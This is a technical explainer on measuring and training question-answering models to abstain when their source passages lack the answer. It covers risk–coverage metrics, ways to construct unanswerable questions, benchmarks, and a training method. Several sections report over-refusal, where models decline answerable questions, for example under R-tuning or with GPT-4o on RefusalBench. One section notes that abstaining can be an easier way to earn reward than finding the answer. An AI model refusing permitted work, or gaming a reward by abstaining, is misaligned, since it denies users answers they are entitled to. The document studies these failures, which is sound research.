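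Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rules in the prompt. The models abstained more as the penalties rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. These models were answering from memory, and the loss in accuracy from abstaining could be different when they have a text to read.

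### Ranking answers by confidence

All of the scores so far describe a model with a fixed rule for abstaining. Many methods instead give each answer a confidence score, and a developer chooses the threshold below which the system abstains. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, evaluate such methods with two quantities:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

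risk = wrong answers / questions answered

In the 200-question example, coverage is 125/200, or 62.5%, and risk is 55/125, or 44%. Lowering the threshold increases coverage and usually increases risk. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

Suppose a system gives five answers which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Answers kept | Coverage | Risk |
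|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% |

The area under the curve is roughly the average of the risks, 0.20 here, and lower is better. It can reach zero only if every answer is right. Even if the system had ranked all three right answers first, the area would be 0.13. Coverage at fixed risk is the largest share of questions the system can answer without exceeding a chosen risk. This system can answer 40% of the questions at a risk limit of 20%, and 80% at a limit of 25%.

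AUROC is another way to score the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, the right answer ranks higher in five of the six such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

All three measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a system that is 99% confident in its best answer and 98% confident in its worst can get a perfect score. Brier loss also depends on the confidence values. If *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is the average of (*p* − *y*)². This squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong answer given with 90% confidence and 0.01 for a right one.

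Brier loss rewards honest confidence. If an answer has a true probability *q* of being right, the expected loss is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

Let *p* be the model's stated confidence and *q* the true probability that its answer is right. The derivative of the expected Brier loss with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the loss is smallest when *p* = *q*. This is why Damani and colleagues add a Brier term to the training reward. The threshold *k*/(1 + *k*) also requires calibrated probabilities, since a good ranking alone does not show which answers have a 75% chance of being right, the threshold when *k* = 3.

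### Learning to predict errors

A developer can train a system to abstain without using any unanswerable questions, by teaching it to predict its own mistakes. Kamath and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from a dataset it had not seen. All the questions had answers. The model got 81% right on SQuAD but only 18–48% on the five other datasets, which included TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

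The simplest confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. This score was unreliable on mixed data. When the probability was 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other data, so no single threshold worked for both.

Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. The calibrator was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and BERT's five highest answer probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other datasets, then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from a third dataset. They averaged the results over all 20 combinations of the second and third datasets.

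| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Area under curve (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.5 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.3 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.5 |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.6 |

The calibrator helped, but its ranking was still far from perfect, especially at 90% accuracy. Part of its advantage came from the passage-length feature. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage lengths differ greatly between datasets, so the calibrator may have partly learned to recognise unfamiliar data.

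The calibrator was of little use for detecting missing evidence. On SQuAD 2.0, it reached an exact match of 54.0 and thresholding the answer probability reached 53.1, compared with 48.9 for always abstaining, even though the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best scores on that dataset. They concluded that recognising unanswerable questions is a very different task from predicting errors on unfamiliar data. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions look much like the answerable ones, and a model trained only on SQuAD 1.1 gets all of them wrong. The distinction between the two tasks doesn't depend on the model, even though BERT is long out of date.

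The two tasks can conflict. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 TriviaQA questions on which the system abstained although its answer would have been right. In a quarter of them, the passage did not contain enough evidence. Those abstentions are correct under the strict rule, but they count as lost coverage on the risk–coverage curve, where answers are scored only by whether they match the reference.

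### How the share of unanswerable questions changes the scores

Half of the questions in the 200-question example are unanswerable, but the proportion varies widely between datasets. Wen and colleagues list 50% for MuSiQue, 20% for QuAC and 1.3% for CoQA. QuAC and CoQA are collections of conversational questions.

Abstention precision depends heavily on this share. If *u* is the share of unanswerable questions, *R* is abstention recall and *F* is the false-abstention rate, then

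precision = *uR* / (*uR* + (1 − *u*)*F*).

With *R* = 0.60 and *F* = 0.15, precision is 0.80 when half the questions are unanswerable. When only 10% are, precision falls to 0.31 and abstention F1 falls from 0.69 to 0.41. The model's behavior is the same, but more of the questions are answerable, so more of its abstentions are wrong. Always abstaining gives an F1 of 2*u*/(1 + *u*), which is 0.18 when *u* is 10% and 0.95 when it is 90%. An abstention F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the share of unanswerable questions. The unsupported-answer rate, the false-abstention rate and AUROC do not depend on this share, as long as the questions within the answerable and unanswerable groups stay similar.

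The share of unanswerable questions also affects where to set the threshold. About a third of SQuAD 2.0's training questions and about half of its test questions are unanswerable. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may be why a threshold tuned on the development set did slightly better than taking the model's most probable output.

A developer without labelled examples cannot tune a threshold in this way. One option, which at least one published system uses, is to abstain on the lower-scoring half of the inputs. Suppose that 20 of 200 questions are unanswerable. The rule declines 100 questions, and even if the score ranks all 20 unanswerable ones at the bottom, the other 80 are answerable. The system therefore refuses at least 80 of the 180 answerable questions, or 44%. For any *u* below one half, the minimum false-abstention rate is

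(1/2 − *u*)/(1 − *u*).

The minimum is zero when *u* = 1/2, so a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions can hide the problem. When most questions are unanswerable, the rule makes the system answer too many. If 160 of the 200 are unanswerable, the system still answers 100, and at least 60 of those answers have no support. Using the median requires no labels, but it works well only if about half the questions are unanswerable, and a developer would usually need labels to know that.

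### Over-refusal with retrieved passages

False abstention can also depend on which passages the model receives. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested models with different mixtures of helpful and irrelevant passages in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI 2026). They define over-refusal as the share of refusals among questions the model should answer. A model should answer a question, under their rule, if it gets the question right often enough over repeated attempts, so a refusal can count as an error even when no passage contains the answer.

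To measure calibration, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on English questions, the Brier loss was 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 when one of the ten was helpful. These figures exclude refusals. They also reflect accuracy as well as calibration, because the loss is low whenever nearly every answer is right and the model is always confident. Whether irrelevant passages raise the loss depends on how confidence is measured. When the model gave a single answer and stated its confidence in it, irrelevant passages lowered the loss from 0.445 to 0.139.

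The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse. One method, R-tuning, trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had answered wrongly. A variant of in-context fine-tuning adds irrelevant passages to the training prompts and trains the model to answer if it knows the answer and refuse otherwise. In the table, the share of correct answers is the reported precision multiplied by the share of questions answered.

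| Model | Over-refusal, ten irrelevant passages (%) | All refusals, ten irrelevant passages (%) | Refusals, one helpful passage in ten (%) | Correct answers, one helpful passage in ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.5 | 36.3 | 0.0 | 86.3 |
| R-tuning | 67.8 | 71.7 | 7.0 | 79.3 |
| In-context fine-tuning | 27.0 | 42.3 | 23.0 | 64.3 |

When given only irrelevant passages, the original model refused 35.5% of the questions it should have been able to answer, close to its 36.3% refusal rate across all questions, so its refusals had little to do with whether it could answer the question. Zhou and colleagues conclude that R-tuning makes over-refusal worse and that in-context fine-tuning reduces it.

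The results differ under the strict rule. If all ten passages are irrelevant, every refusal is correct, and R-tuning does best. Every refusal is a false abstention if one passage contains the answer. In-context fine-tuning does worst in this case, making the model refuse almost a quarter of the questions and lowering correct answers by 22 points.

The paper's measure of overall accuracy shows a smaller drop for that model, from 86.3% to 78.7%. The measure gives credit for refusing questions that the model could not answer from memory, even when the helpful passage answers them. Zhou and colleagues advise caution with the refusal scores in this condition because they did not relabel the questions to account for the passage.

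### Recognising an abstention

Every figure above depends on which responses are counted as abstentions. If a model always declines in the same words, as Li and colleagues train theirs to do, a program can look for an exact match. When the wording varies, searching for a list of phrases misses some abstentions and flags some answers. A search for "don't know" would miss the abstention "The passages only mention where she studied" and flag the answer "I don't know who published the book, but its author was born in Bergen."

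If the program misses an abstention, it records an unsupported answer when the question is unanswerable and a wrong answer when the question is answerable. The wrong answer should have been counted as a false abstention, so the model looks less cautious than it is.

Some earlier studies used sentence embeddings to measure how similar a response was to typical refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected this method because abstentions take too many forms, and used a language model as a judge instead. To choose the judge, they labelled 300 responses by hand, used half to develop its instructions, and tested three candidates on the other half.

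| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

They chose the smallest model because it was cheapest and about as accurate as the other two, though the three make different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o was rarely wrong when it labelled a response as an abstention, but it missed almost a quarter of the real ones. At that rate, it would find only 46 of the 60 correct abstentions in the 200-question example, and the unsupported-answer rate would appear to be 54% instead of 40%. Llama 3.1 8B missed fewer abstentions but mistook more answers for abstentions.

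The judge's instructions can also affect the result. In AbstentionBench, the judge's prompt includes the label for whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. When a response is ambiguous, the judge may favor the label, which would inflate the tested model's score. Zhou and colleagues combine a judge with exact matching and a filter for refusal words, so that their labels do not depend on one method.

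## How can unanswerable questions be made from answerable ones?

A program makes a constructed negative by changing the text or the question so that the answer no longer follows from the text. The table shows the usual ways of doing this for the *Grey Harbour* question, starting from passages A, B and C.

| Construction | Result | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the context | No passages | None |
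| Pair with a random passage | "Copper melts at 1,085 °C" | None |
| Pair with a similar passage | C only | The reference answer, to screen out passages that contain it |
| Remove all support | C only | Marks for every supporting passage |
| Remove one supporting passage | A and C, or B and C | Marks for every supporting passage |
| Replace the linking name | A, C and "Nora Lind was born in Bergen" | Marks for the supporting passages, and the linking name |
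| Rewrite the question | A, B and C, with "Where did the author of *Grey Harbour* die?" | None for fixed rules, example pairs for a trained generator |

Any of these constructions can produce a false label, where the program marks a question as unanswerable although the context still answers it. A model that reads such a context correctly then loses credit for its answer. Let *e* be the share of false labels among the constructed negatives, *r* the model's true unsupported-answer rate and *f* its false-abstention rate. The measured unsupported-answer rate is

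(1 − *e*)*r* + *e*(1 − *f*).

False labels distort the measured unsupported-answer rate more for better models. Suppose that 10% of the labels are false. A weak model with *r* = 40% and *f* = 15% appears to have a rate of 44.5%, close to its true rate of 40%. A good model with *r* = *f* = 5% appears to have a rate of 14%, almost three times its true rate.

### Replacing the whole context

A blank context tests whether the model still answers when it is given no text. The "unanswerable" label is almost always right, except for questions that need no text, such as sums. But the model can pass by detecting that the text is missing, without comparing any evidence with the question.

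A random passage is only slightly harder for the model. It will seldom contain the answer, so false labels are rare, but the model only has to notice that the passage is off topic. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed how little a model may learn from such pairs. They trained T5-XL, a 2020 language model, on questions from Natural Questions, some paired with the right passage and some with a random one. For the random pairs, the target output was "unanswerable."

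For harder tests, ChatGPT wrote two kinds of passage. One kind discussed the question without giving the answer. For a question about who plays King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, the passage praised the performance but did not name the actor. The other kind mentioned the answer but not the question, for example by describing the actor, Jack Gleeson, walking through Dublin.

| Training data | Abstains, random passage (%) | Abstains, passage about the question (%) | Abstains, passage mentioning the answer (%) |
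|---|---|---|---|
| Right and random passages | 98.0 | 1.1 | 68.1 |
| The same, plus SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The model trained on random pairs learned to recognise when the passage and the question were about different subjects, so it answered almost every time the passage was on topic. Retrievers return passages that resemble the question, so on-topic passages are the ones that matter in practice.

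The remedy in the second row worked, but it needed annotated unanswerable examples, which crowdworkers had written for SQuAD 2.0. The scores also cover only unanswerable questions, so they do not show whether the second model declined more of the answerable ones.

Pairing a question with a similar passage can produce on-topic unanswerable examples without new annotation. A search program ranks passages by similarity to the question and keeps the highest-ranked one that does not contain the reference answer. This tests whether the model can distinguish a related passage from a supporting one. The "unanswerable" label is wrong if the passage gives the answer in other words. For example, if the reference answer is "Bergen, Norway," an exact string search would mark the question as unanswerable from a passage that says only "Bergen."

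The passage may also be less similar to the question than intended. Clark and Gardner made negatives for SQuAD by pairing each question with another paragraph from the same article, chosen by TF-IDF, a measure of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the chosen paragraph often had little to do with the question because there were so few to choose from. The passage may also lack anything that could pass for an answer. In another dataset of automatically generated negatives, 65% of the examples had no plausible wrong answer, which makes them easy to recognize as unanswerable.

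### Removing the evidence

A program can also delete the supporting passages from the original context. If it deletes both A and B, only distractors remain, and the test is much like the one with a similar passage. If it deletes only one, part of the evidence remains, and the model has to detect that the rest is missing.

The two gaps test different things. Without B, the passages no longer mention Bergen, and a model may wrongly answer "Oslo." Without A, "Bergen" is still there, and the model has to detect that nothing links Ida Venn to the book. A program that deletes one supporting passage at random mixes these two tests. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) reports that exactly one supporting passage contained the answer in 502 of 700 HotpotQA questions, and that 58% of supporting passages contained it overall. Since each question has two supporting passages, these figures imply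 that both contained the answer in roughly 155 questions and neither did in about 40.

The passage that supplies the linking name also tends to resemble the question more than the passage containing the answer does. In 543 HotpotQA questions with a linking person or thing, a standard similarity score separated the linking passage from distractors with an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.796 for the answer passage. Deleting the answer passage therefore usually leaves a context that still looks relevant, which makes the test harder.

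An "unanswerable" label can be false for several reasons. The simplest is duplicate evidence, such as an unmarked passage that calls Venn "the Bergen-born novelist." Another is a question that already states the link passage A provides. "Where was Ida Venn, the author of *Grey Harbour*, born?" needs only passage B, so it can still be answered after A is deleted.

Some questions fall between answerable and unanswerable. Trivedi and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question that asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* was best known for. The context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can find the answer without learning who wrote the book. If a program deletes the passage that names the author, the context no longer strictly establishes the answer, but a reader could still easily pick it.

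Another problem is that a comparison question can remain answerable after one of its supporting passages is deleted. Suppose the question is whether Ida Venn and Nora Lind were both Norwegian, and separate passages give the two women's nationalities. If Lind was Danish, her passage is enough to show that the answer is no, even without the passage about Venn. Comparison questions make up about 20% of HotpotQA, according to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023).

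To guard against duplicates in MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues choose one of the simple questions behind each harder one and exclude every passage that contains its answer, including passages not marked as support. If they chose "Where was Ida Venn born?", they would exclude every passage containing "Bergen". Choosing "Who wrote *Grey Harbour*?" would exclude every passage containing "Ida Venn", which means A, B and C. They then add distractors until the context has 20 paragraphs, so that it is no shorter than the original. The context can still include a passage that gives the answer in different words.

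### The cost of marking support

These deletions require someone to mark where the evidence is, though no one has to write an unanswerable question. For each HotpotQA question, crowdworkers marked two supporting passages and up to five sentences within them. MuSiQue records the supporting passages and the answer to each simple question, but does not mark sentences. Trivedi and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $11,000 to compose its questions. To use the same method on a company's manuals, a developer would first have to collect similar marks.

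TriviaQA provides only the answer string. A passage can contain that string without supporting the answer, as in the sentence about where *Grey Harbour* was printed, or support the answer without containing the string, as in the "Bergen, Norway" example.

A researcher could make a question unanswerable by deleting every document that contains the answer string. Most of the resulting labels would be right, but the deletion would also remove distractors that mention the answer, which are among the hardest. A bigger problem is that the evidence fails to answer a fifth to a quarter of the original TriviaQA questions, and those questions would be wrongly labeled answerable. TriviaQA also has no ready-made negatives, because it excludes documents that do not contain the answer.

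### Replacing the linking name

Deletion makes a context shorter unless something fills the gap. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, avoid this by replacing the name of the linking person or thing in the later passage only. In the example, Ida Venn is still the book's author in passage A, but the person born in Bergen in passage B is now Nora Lind. The answer string is still present and the passages look much as before, so the model has to check whether they are about the same person.

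This construction needs more labels than deletion does, because the program needs to identify which passages form the chain, their order, and the name that links them. MuSiQue records the answer to each step, and 2WikiMultiHopQA records the chain of facts. HotpotQA marks the supporting passages but not the answers to the intermediate steps, so a program has to infer the linking name.

Han and colleagues' program checked 6,944 candidates from MuSiQue's training data and kept 89.2% of them. In 172 cases, another passage mentioned the linking name and rebuilt the chain, as "Ida Venn often returned to Bergen, the city of her birth" would, so labeling the question unanswerable would have been wrong. In another 487 cases, the linking name was part of the answer. For example, if the question asked for the museum about the book's author and the answer was "Ida Venn House," replacing the name would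 also change the answer. The program compares strings and recorded chains, and no person reviewed the results, so it could miss a passage that restores the link in other words.

The new name may look out of place, so a model could detect the edit without following the chain. Other constructions also leave traces, which can inflate scores.

### Rewriting the question

The remaining option is to keep the context and change the question. "Where did the author of *Grey Harbour* die?" uses nearly the same words as the original and asks for the same type of answer, but the passages do not contain that answer. This tests whether the model responds to the exact question or just returns a city named in the passages.

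Jia and Liang wrote rules that swap names and numbers for similar ones and replace nouns and adjectives with their antonyms. The rules need no labelled examples, but they cover a narrow range of unanswerable questions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 by type, swaps of names, numbers and dates made up 21% and antonyms 20%. The rest included negations, impossible conditions and questions on points that the paragraph did not cover.

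To compare the three sources of negatives, Rajpurkar and colleagues then trained and tested the same models on SQuAD's answerable questions plus negatives from one source at a time. They used the same articles each time, with about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable test questions.

| Source of negatives | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SQuAD 2.0) | 67.6 |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 83.0 |
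| Rule-based rewriting | 89.6 |

The 2018 models detected the automatic negatives much more easily. Current models would score higher on all three sets, but a model can still do well on constructed negatives and have much more trouble with questions that people wrote to be confusing. About half of the 2018 models' wrong answers to the unanswerable questions exactly matched the crowdworkers' plausible wrong answers.

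Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, tried to close the gap by training a generator on questions written by crowdworkers. They paired an answerable question with an unanswerable one when the same span of text was the answer to the first and a plausible wrong answer to the second. For example, "Victoria Department of Education" is the answer to "What organization runs the public schools in Victoria?" and a plausible wrong answer to the same question about waste management. The generator trained on 17,475 such pairs from SQuAD 2.0, so it too depended on annotated unanswerable examples.

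The researchers had three people rate 100 questions from each source without knowing which source each question came from. They also generated 69,090 questions, trained BERT on them, and then trained it further on SQuAD 2.0. The last column shows how much this raised F1, which was 77.4 with SQuAD 2.0 alone.

| Source of questions | Judged unanswerable | Relevance (1 to 3) | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
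| Retrieved from other articles | 96% | 1.52 | 0.4 |
| Rule-based rewriting | Not rated | Not rated | 1.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' generator | 65% | 2.95 | 1.9 |
| Crowdworkers | 95% | 2.96 | – |

The retrieved questions had reliable labels but were mostly irrelevant. The generated ones were as relevant as the crowdworkers', but about a third could still be answered. Over half of the generator's questions added a negation, and the effect of a negation depends on where it goes. Removing words can also leave a question answerable. A simpler model the researchers built for comparison dropped "in Victoria" from a question about church schools there, and the paragraph still answered it.

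The generated questions still helped most in training, perhaps because the final round on SQuAD 2.0 undid some of the harm from false labels. But they would make a poor test, because with 35% of the labels false, a perfect model would be scored as giving unsupported answers to 35% of the questions.

### Requests for any document collection

These constructions all start from an existing dataset, but a company with its own documents may have no questions at all. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, a program that generates six categories of unanswerable requests for any collection of documents. The last two columns show how often two models responded acceptably when they answered from the documents for TriviaQA.

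| Category | Example | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "Is a pet allowed?", with no location | 17 | 30 |
| False presupposition | When the first Disney resort in Georgia opened (there is none) | 81 | 94 |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn purple into time?" | 46 | 79 |
| Modality-limited | Asking a text-only system for a photo | 32 | 88 |
| Safety-concerned | A harmful request related to the documents | 58 | 76 |
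| Out-of-database | A related question that the documents do not answer | 81 | 95 |

For the first five categories, a language model reads a randomly chosen document, writes a request and explains why it fits the category. A second prompt then checks the request. For out-of-database requests, the program extracts key phrases from the collection, finds recent news articles about them, and has the language model write a question and answer from each article. It then searches the collection for passages related to the question and keeps the question only if none of them answers it. If the search misses a passage that answers the question, the question is wrongly labeled unanswerable.

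UAEval4RAG uses language models to calculate two ratios. The unanswered ratio is the share of requests that the system rejects. The acceptable ratio is the share of responses that meet the criteria for their category. Asking "Which building do you mean?" is an acceptable response to the question about pets, but it counts as a request for clarification, not a rejection. A refusal to show a photo counts as a rejection, but it is acceptable only if the system explains that it cannot handle images.

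Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two collections and found that 92% fitted their category. They then tested 27 combinations of search components and found that none was best for every collection. On TriviaQA, one combination answered 88.4% of the answerable questions correctly, the highest score, but its acceptable ratio was only 49.0%. The combination with the highest acceptable ratio, 59.3%, answered 83.6% correctly.

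The prompt mattered more. On MuSiQue, a more restrictive prompt raised the acceptable ratio from 61.7% to 85.8% but lowered correct answers from 49.0% to 44.0%. Another prompt raised the acceptable ratio only two points further and cut correct answers to 16.0%. On TriviaQA, the first of these prompts raised the acceptable ratio from 53.2% to 84.3% without reducing correct answers.

The acceptable ratio is a poor measure of groundedness because most of the categories have little to do with missing evidence. GPT-4o's overall ratio, the average of the table's six rows, is 52.5%, but it reached 81% on out-of-database requests, the category closest to a missing passage. A developer who wants to know whether a system answers only from its documents should look at that row separately.

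Even there, a correct-looking answer may come from memory. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used UAEval4RAG to make out-of-database questions for two large document collections. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 26–39% of them correctly, although the documents supposedly lacked the answers. Either the models had memorized the answers or the documents contained them after all.

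Liu and colleagues' own generator makes questions that need two to six pieces of text, at least one of them from a recent article outside the collection. The collection may therefore still hold part of the evidence, as it does when someone removes one supporting passage. The generator checks each question against the ten most relevant passages, and a language model then judges whether the question needs all of its evidence. The same three models answered 12–19% of these questions correctly. That is an improvement, but it suggests that recent sources and automatic checks do not fully prevent models from answering from memory or leftover evidence.

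### Controlled edits

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) again edits questions that have a known answer, but with more control over the flaws introduced. It uses 176 written instructions for adding a flaw to a question or its context. The flaws are of six types: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion that the facts cannot settle. Each type comes in three strengths. A weak edit should leave the question answerable, while a medium or strong one should make the model refuse. The weak edits test whether a minor flaw is enough to make a model refuse.

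For example, one question is about when the East India Company took control of India. The edit shortens the name to "the company" and adds a mention of the Dutch East India Company to the context, which makes the question ambiguous.

Four language models made the edits and each judged the results. Muhamed and colleagues kept an edit only if all four approved. A single judge would have been unreliable. On questions with several documents, Amazon's Nova Pro approved 99% of its own edits, while Claude 4 Sonnet approved 38% of them. An expert then checked 180 surviving edits from each version of the benchmark and accepted 93.1% of those with a single document and 88.3% of those with several. The method needs no annotated unanswerable questions, but people had to design the edits, and the original questions came from datasets with human-made labels.

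The researchers tested more than 30 models from 2025 and earlier. Their main score, refusal accuracy, gives credit only if the model refuses and names the right type of flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score with a single document, 73.0%, but scored 36.1% with several. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score with several documents, 47.4%. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for longer improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

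Refusal accuracy understates how often models abstain because it doesn't count refusals made for the wrong reason. The next table instead shows how often models answered, on average.

| Edited question | Answered, single document (%) | Answered, several documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Still answerable | 66 | 54 |
| Missing information | 12 | 57 |
| Ambiguity | 50 | 32 |
| Contradiction | 12 | 44 |
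| False premise | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong level of detail | 6 | 53 |
| Request for an opinion | 10 | 33 |

When given a single document with the wrong level of detail, the models almost always declined to answer, but they named the right reason only 8% of the time. They usually said that information was missing, which is a reasonable description of the problem. These responses count as successes in a study of abstention.

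The row for missing information is the closest to removing a passage. With a single document, the models recognised most of these cases. With several, they answered 57% of the questions that lacked needed information and 54% of those that were still answerable, so on average their decision to answer barely depended on whether the information was there. False labels may explain part of this, because another document can supply a fact that the edit removed from the first, but the expert's acceptance rate suggests that they are not the main cause.

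With a single document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. The answerable questions all had a weak flaw, so the 60% figure probably overstates how often GPT-4o would refuse ordinary ones.

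## Does training with the evidence removed teach a model to abstain?

Constructed negatives can serve as training data as well as tests. Researchers usually train a model to answer from documents by giving it questions and their supporting passages, with the reference answers as targets. This answer-only training includes no contexts without support. Li and colleagues argue that this leaves the model's behavior in such contexts to chance. Their method, Regime Boundary Alignment, adds such examples by deleting the evidence from the context.

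### The gap in answer-only training

Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. For one example, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the target text. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1 and rises as *p* falls.

Suppose a model gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.8 given passages A and B, and 0.5 when the distractor C is added. The losses are 0.22 and 0.69, which add up to about 0.92. The total is the same whether the model would abstain or answer "Oslo" given passage C alone, because neither loss depends on that case.

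Li and colleagues prove that minimising the answer-only loss does not determine how a model responds to an unsupported context. They assume a finite set of training examples, one target per input, and a model that can set its probabilities for each input independently. The loss has no term for unsupported contexts, so two models that agree on the supported contexts have the same loss even if they respond differently to unsupported ones. If the loss also includes a term for abstaining on unsupported contexts, with any positive weight, only a model that abstains on them with probability 1 can reach the minimum.

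The proposition does not show that a trained model must guess. In a real network, the same parameters process every context, so training on supported contexts also changes the model's behavior in unsupported ones, for better or worse. There is some evidence that it gets worse, since *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that fine-tuning can erode abstention. In Li and colleagues' own experiment, the model answered every unsupported question both before and after answer-only training, so the training did not create the habit.

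A model that always answers may still depend on its evidence. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) reports that removing the marked support from fine-tuned models' full contexts lowered F1 by 0.54 on HotpotQA and by 0.49 on both 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whereas removing matched distractors changed it by at most 0.06. The models therefore needed the supporting passages to answer correctly, but they had not learned to decline when those passages were missing.

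### Three versions of each context

Regime Boundary Alignment trains the model on three versions of the context for each question.

| Context | Passages in the example | Target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | A and B | "Bergen" | 1 |
| Support and distractor | A, B and C | "Bergen" | 1 |
| Distractor only | C | "Insufficient information." | 0.5 |

The question and the distractor stay the same, so the model cannot tell from the question alone whether to answer. The mixed context, which contains both support and distractor, keeps the model from learning to abstain whenever it sees a distractor. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) gives an independent reason to include such contexts. Abstaining can be an easier way to earn a reward than finding the right answer, so a model may abstain too often unless it is also trained to answer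 from sufficient but noisy evidence.

The loss for one question is

*L* = *ℓ*(answer, support) + *α* *ℓ*(answer, support and distractor) + *γ* *ℓ*(abstention, distractor),

where each *ℓ* is the −ln *p* of the target in that context, *α* is 1 and *γ* is 0.5. If the model in the example gives the abstention a probability of 0.1 when it sees only passage C, that term adds 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15, and the total is 2.07. Raising the probability to 0.9 would lower the total to 0.97. Setting *γ* to 0 turns the method into answer-only training, which Li and colleagues use as their main comparison.

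They also prove that a low loss guarantees the right preferences on the training examples. If the model assigns the wrong response at least as much probability as the target, the target's probability is at most 1/2, so the loss on that target is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The weighted number of wrong preferences is therefore at most *L*/ln 2. Because the smallest weight is 0.5, a loss below 0.35 rules out any wrong preference for that question. The guarantee does not cover new questions, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

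### The main result

Li and colleagues built 2,147 training triplets, each with the three contexts for one question, from 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and TriviaQA. For 2,000 of them, they retrieved distractors with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The other 147 were hard examples from TriviaQA. TriviaQA does not mark supporting passages, so some of its "supported" examples probably train the model to answer without support.

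The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, three times with different random seeds. They tested it on 863 new questions, once with support and once with only distractors. The table gives averages over the four datasets, with accuracy measured by exact match.

| Model | Correct with support (%) | Unsupported-answer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.85 | 100.00 |
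| Untrained, with an instruction to abstain | 30.06 | 33.15 |
| Divide-Then-Align | 33.74 | 100.00 |
| Answer-only training | 66.13 | 100.00 |
| Abstention targets only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distractors from other questions | 65.62 | 66.58 |
| Without the 147 hard examples | 64.64 | 0.00 |
| Regime Boundary Alignment | 66.13 | 0.00 |

Training on all three contexts reduced the unsupported-answer rate from 100% to 0% and left the median accuracy at 66.13%. The median stayed exactly the same partly by coincidence, since accuracy rose slightly on MuSiQue and fell by 1.2 to 1.5 points on the other datasets. Li and colleagues estimated the difference in accuracy with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result for many random resamples of the test questions. They found a loss of 0.58 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.84 to a gain of 0.67. The training may therefore have reduced accuracy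 slightly, but a large loss is unlikely on this test.

The model achieved this while still answering almost all supported questions. Its abstention F1 was at least 99.88% in every run, so it can have made almost no false abstentions. On the third of supported questions that it missed, it must therefore have given wrong answers, or correct answers in a form that exact match rejects. The unsupported-answer rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B also fell from 100% to 0%, while their accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points.

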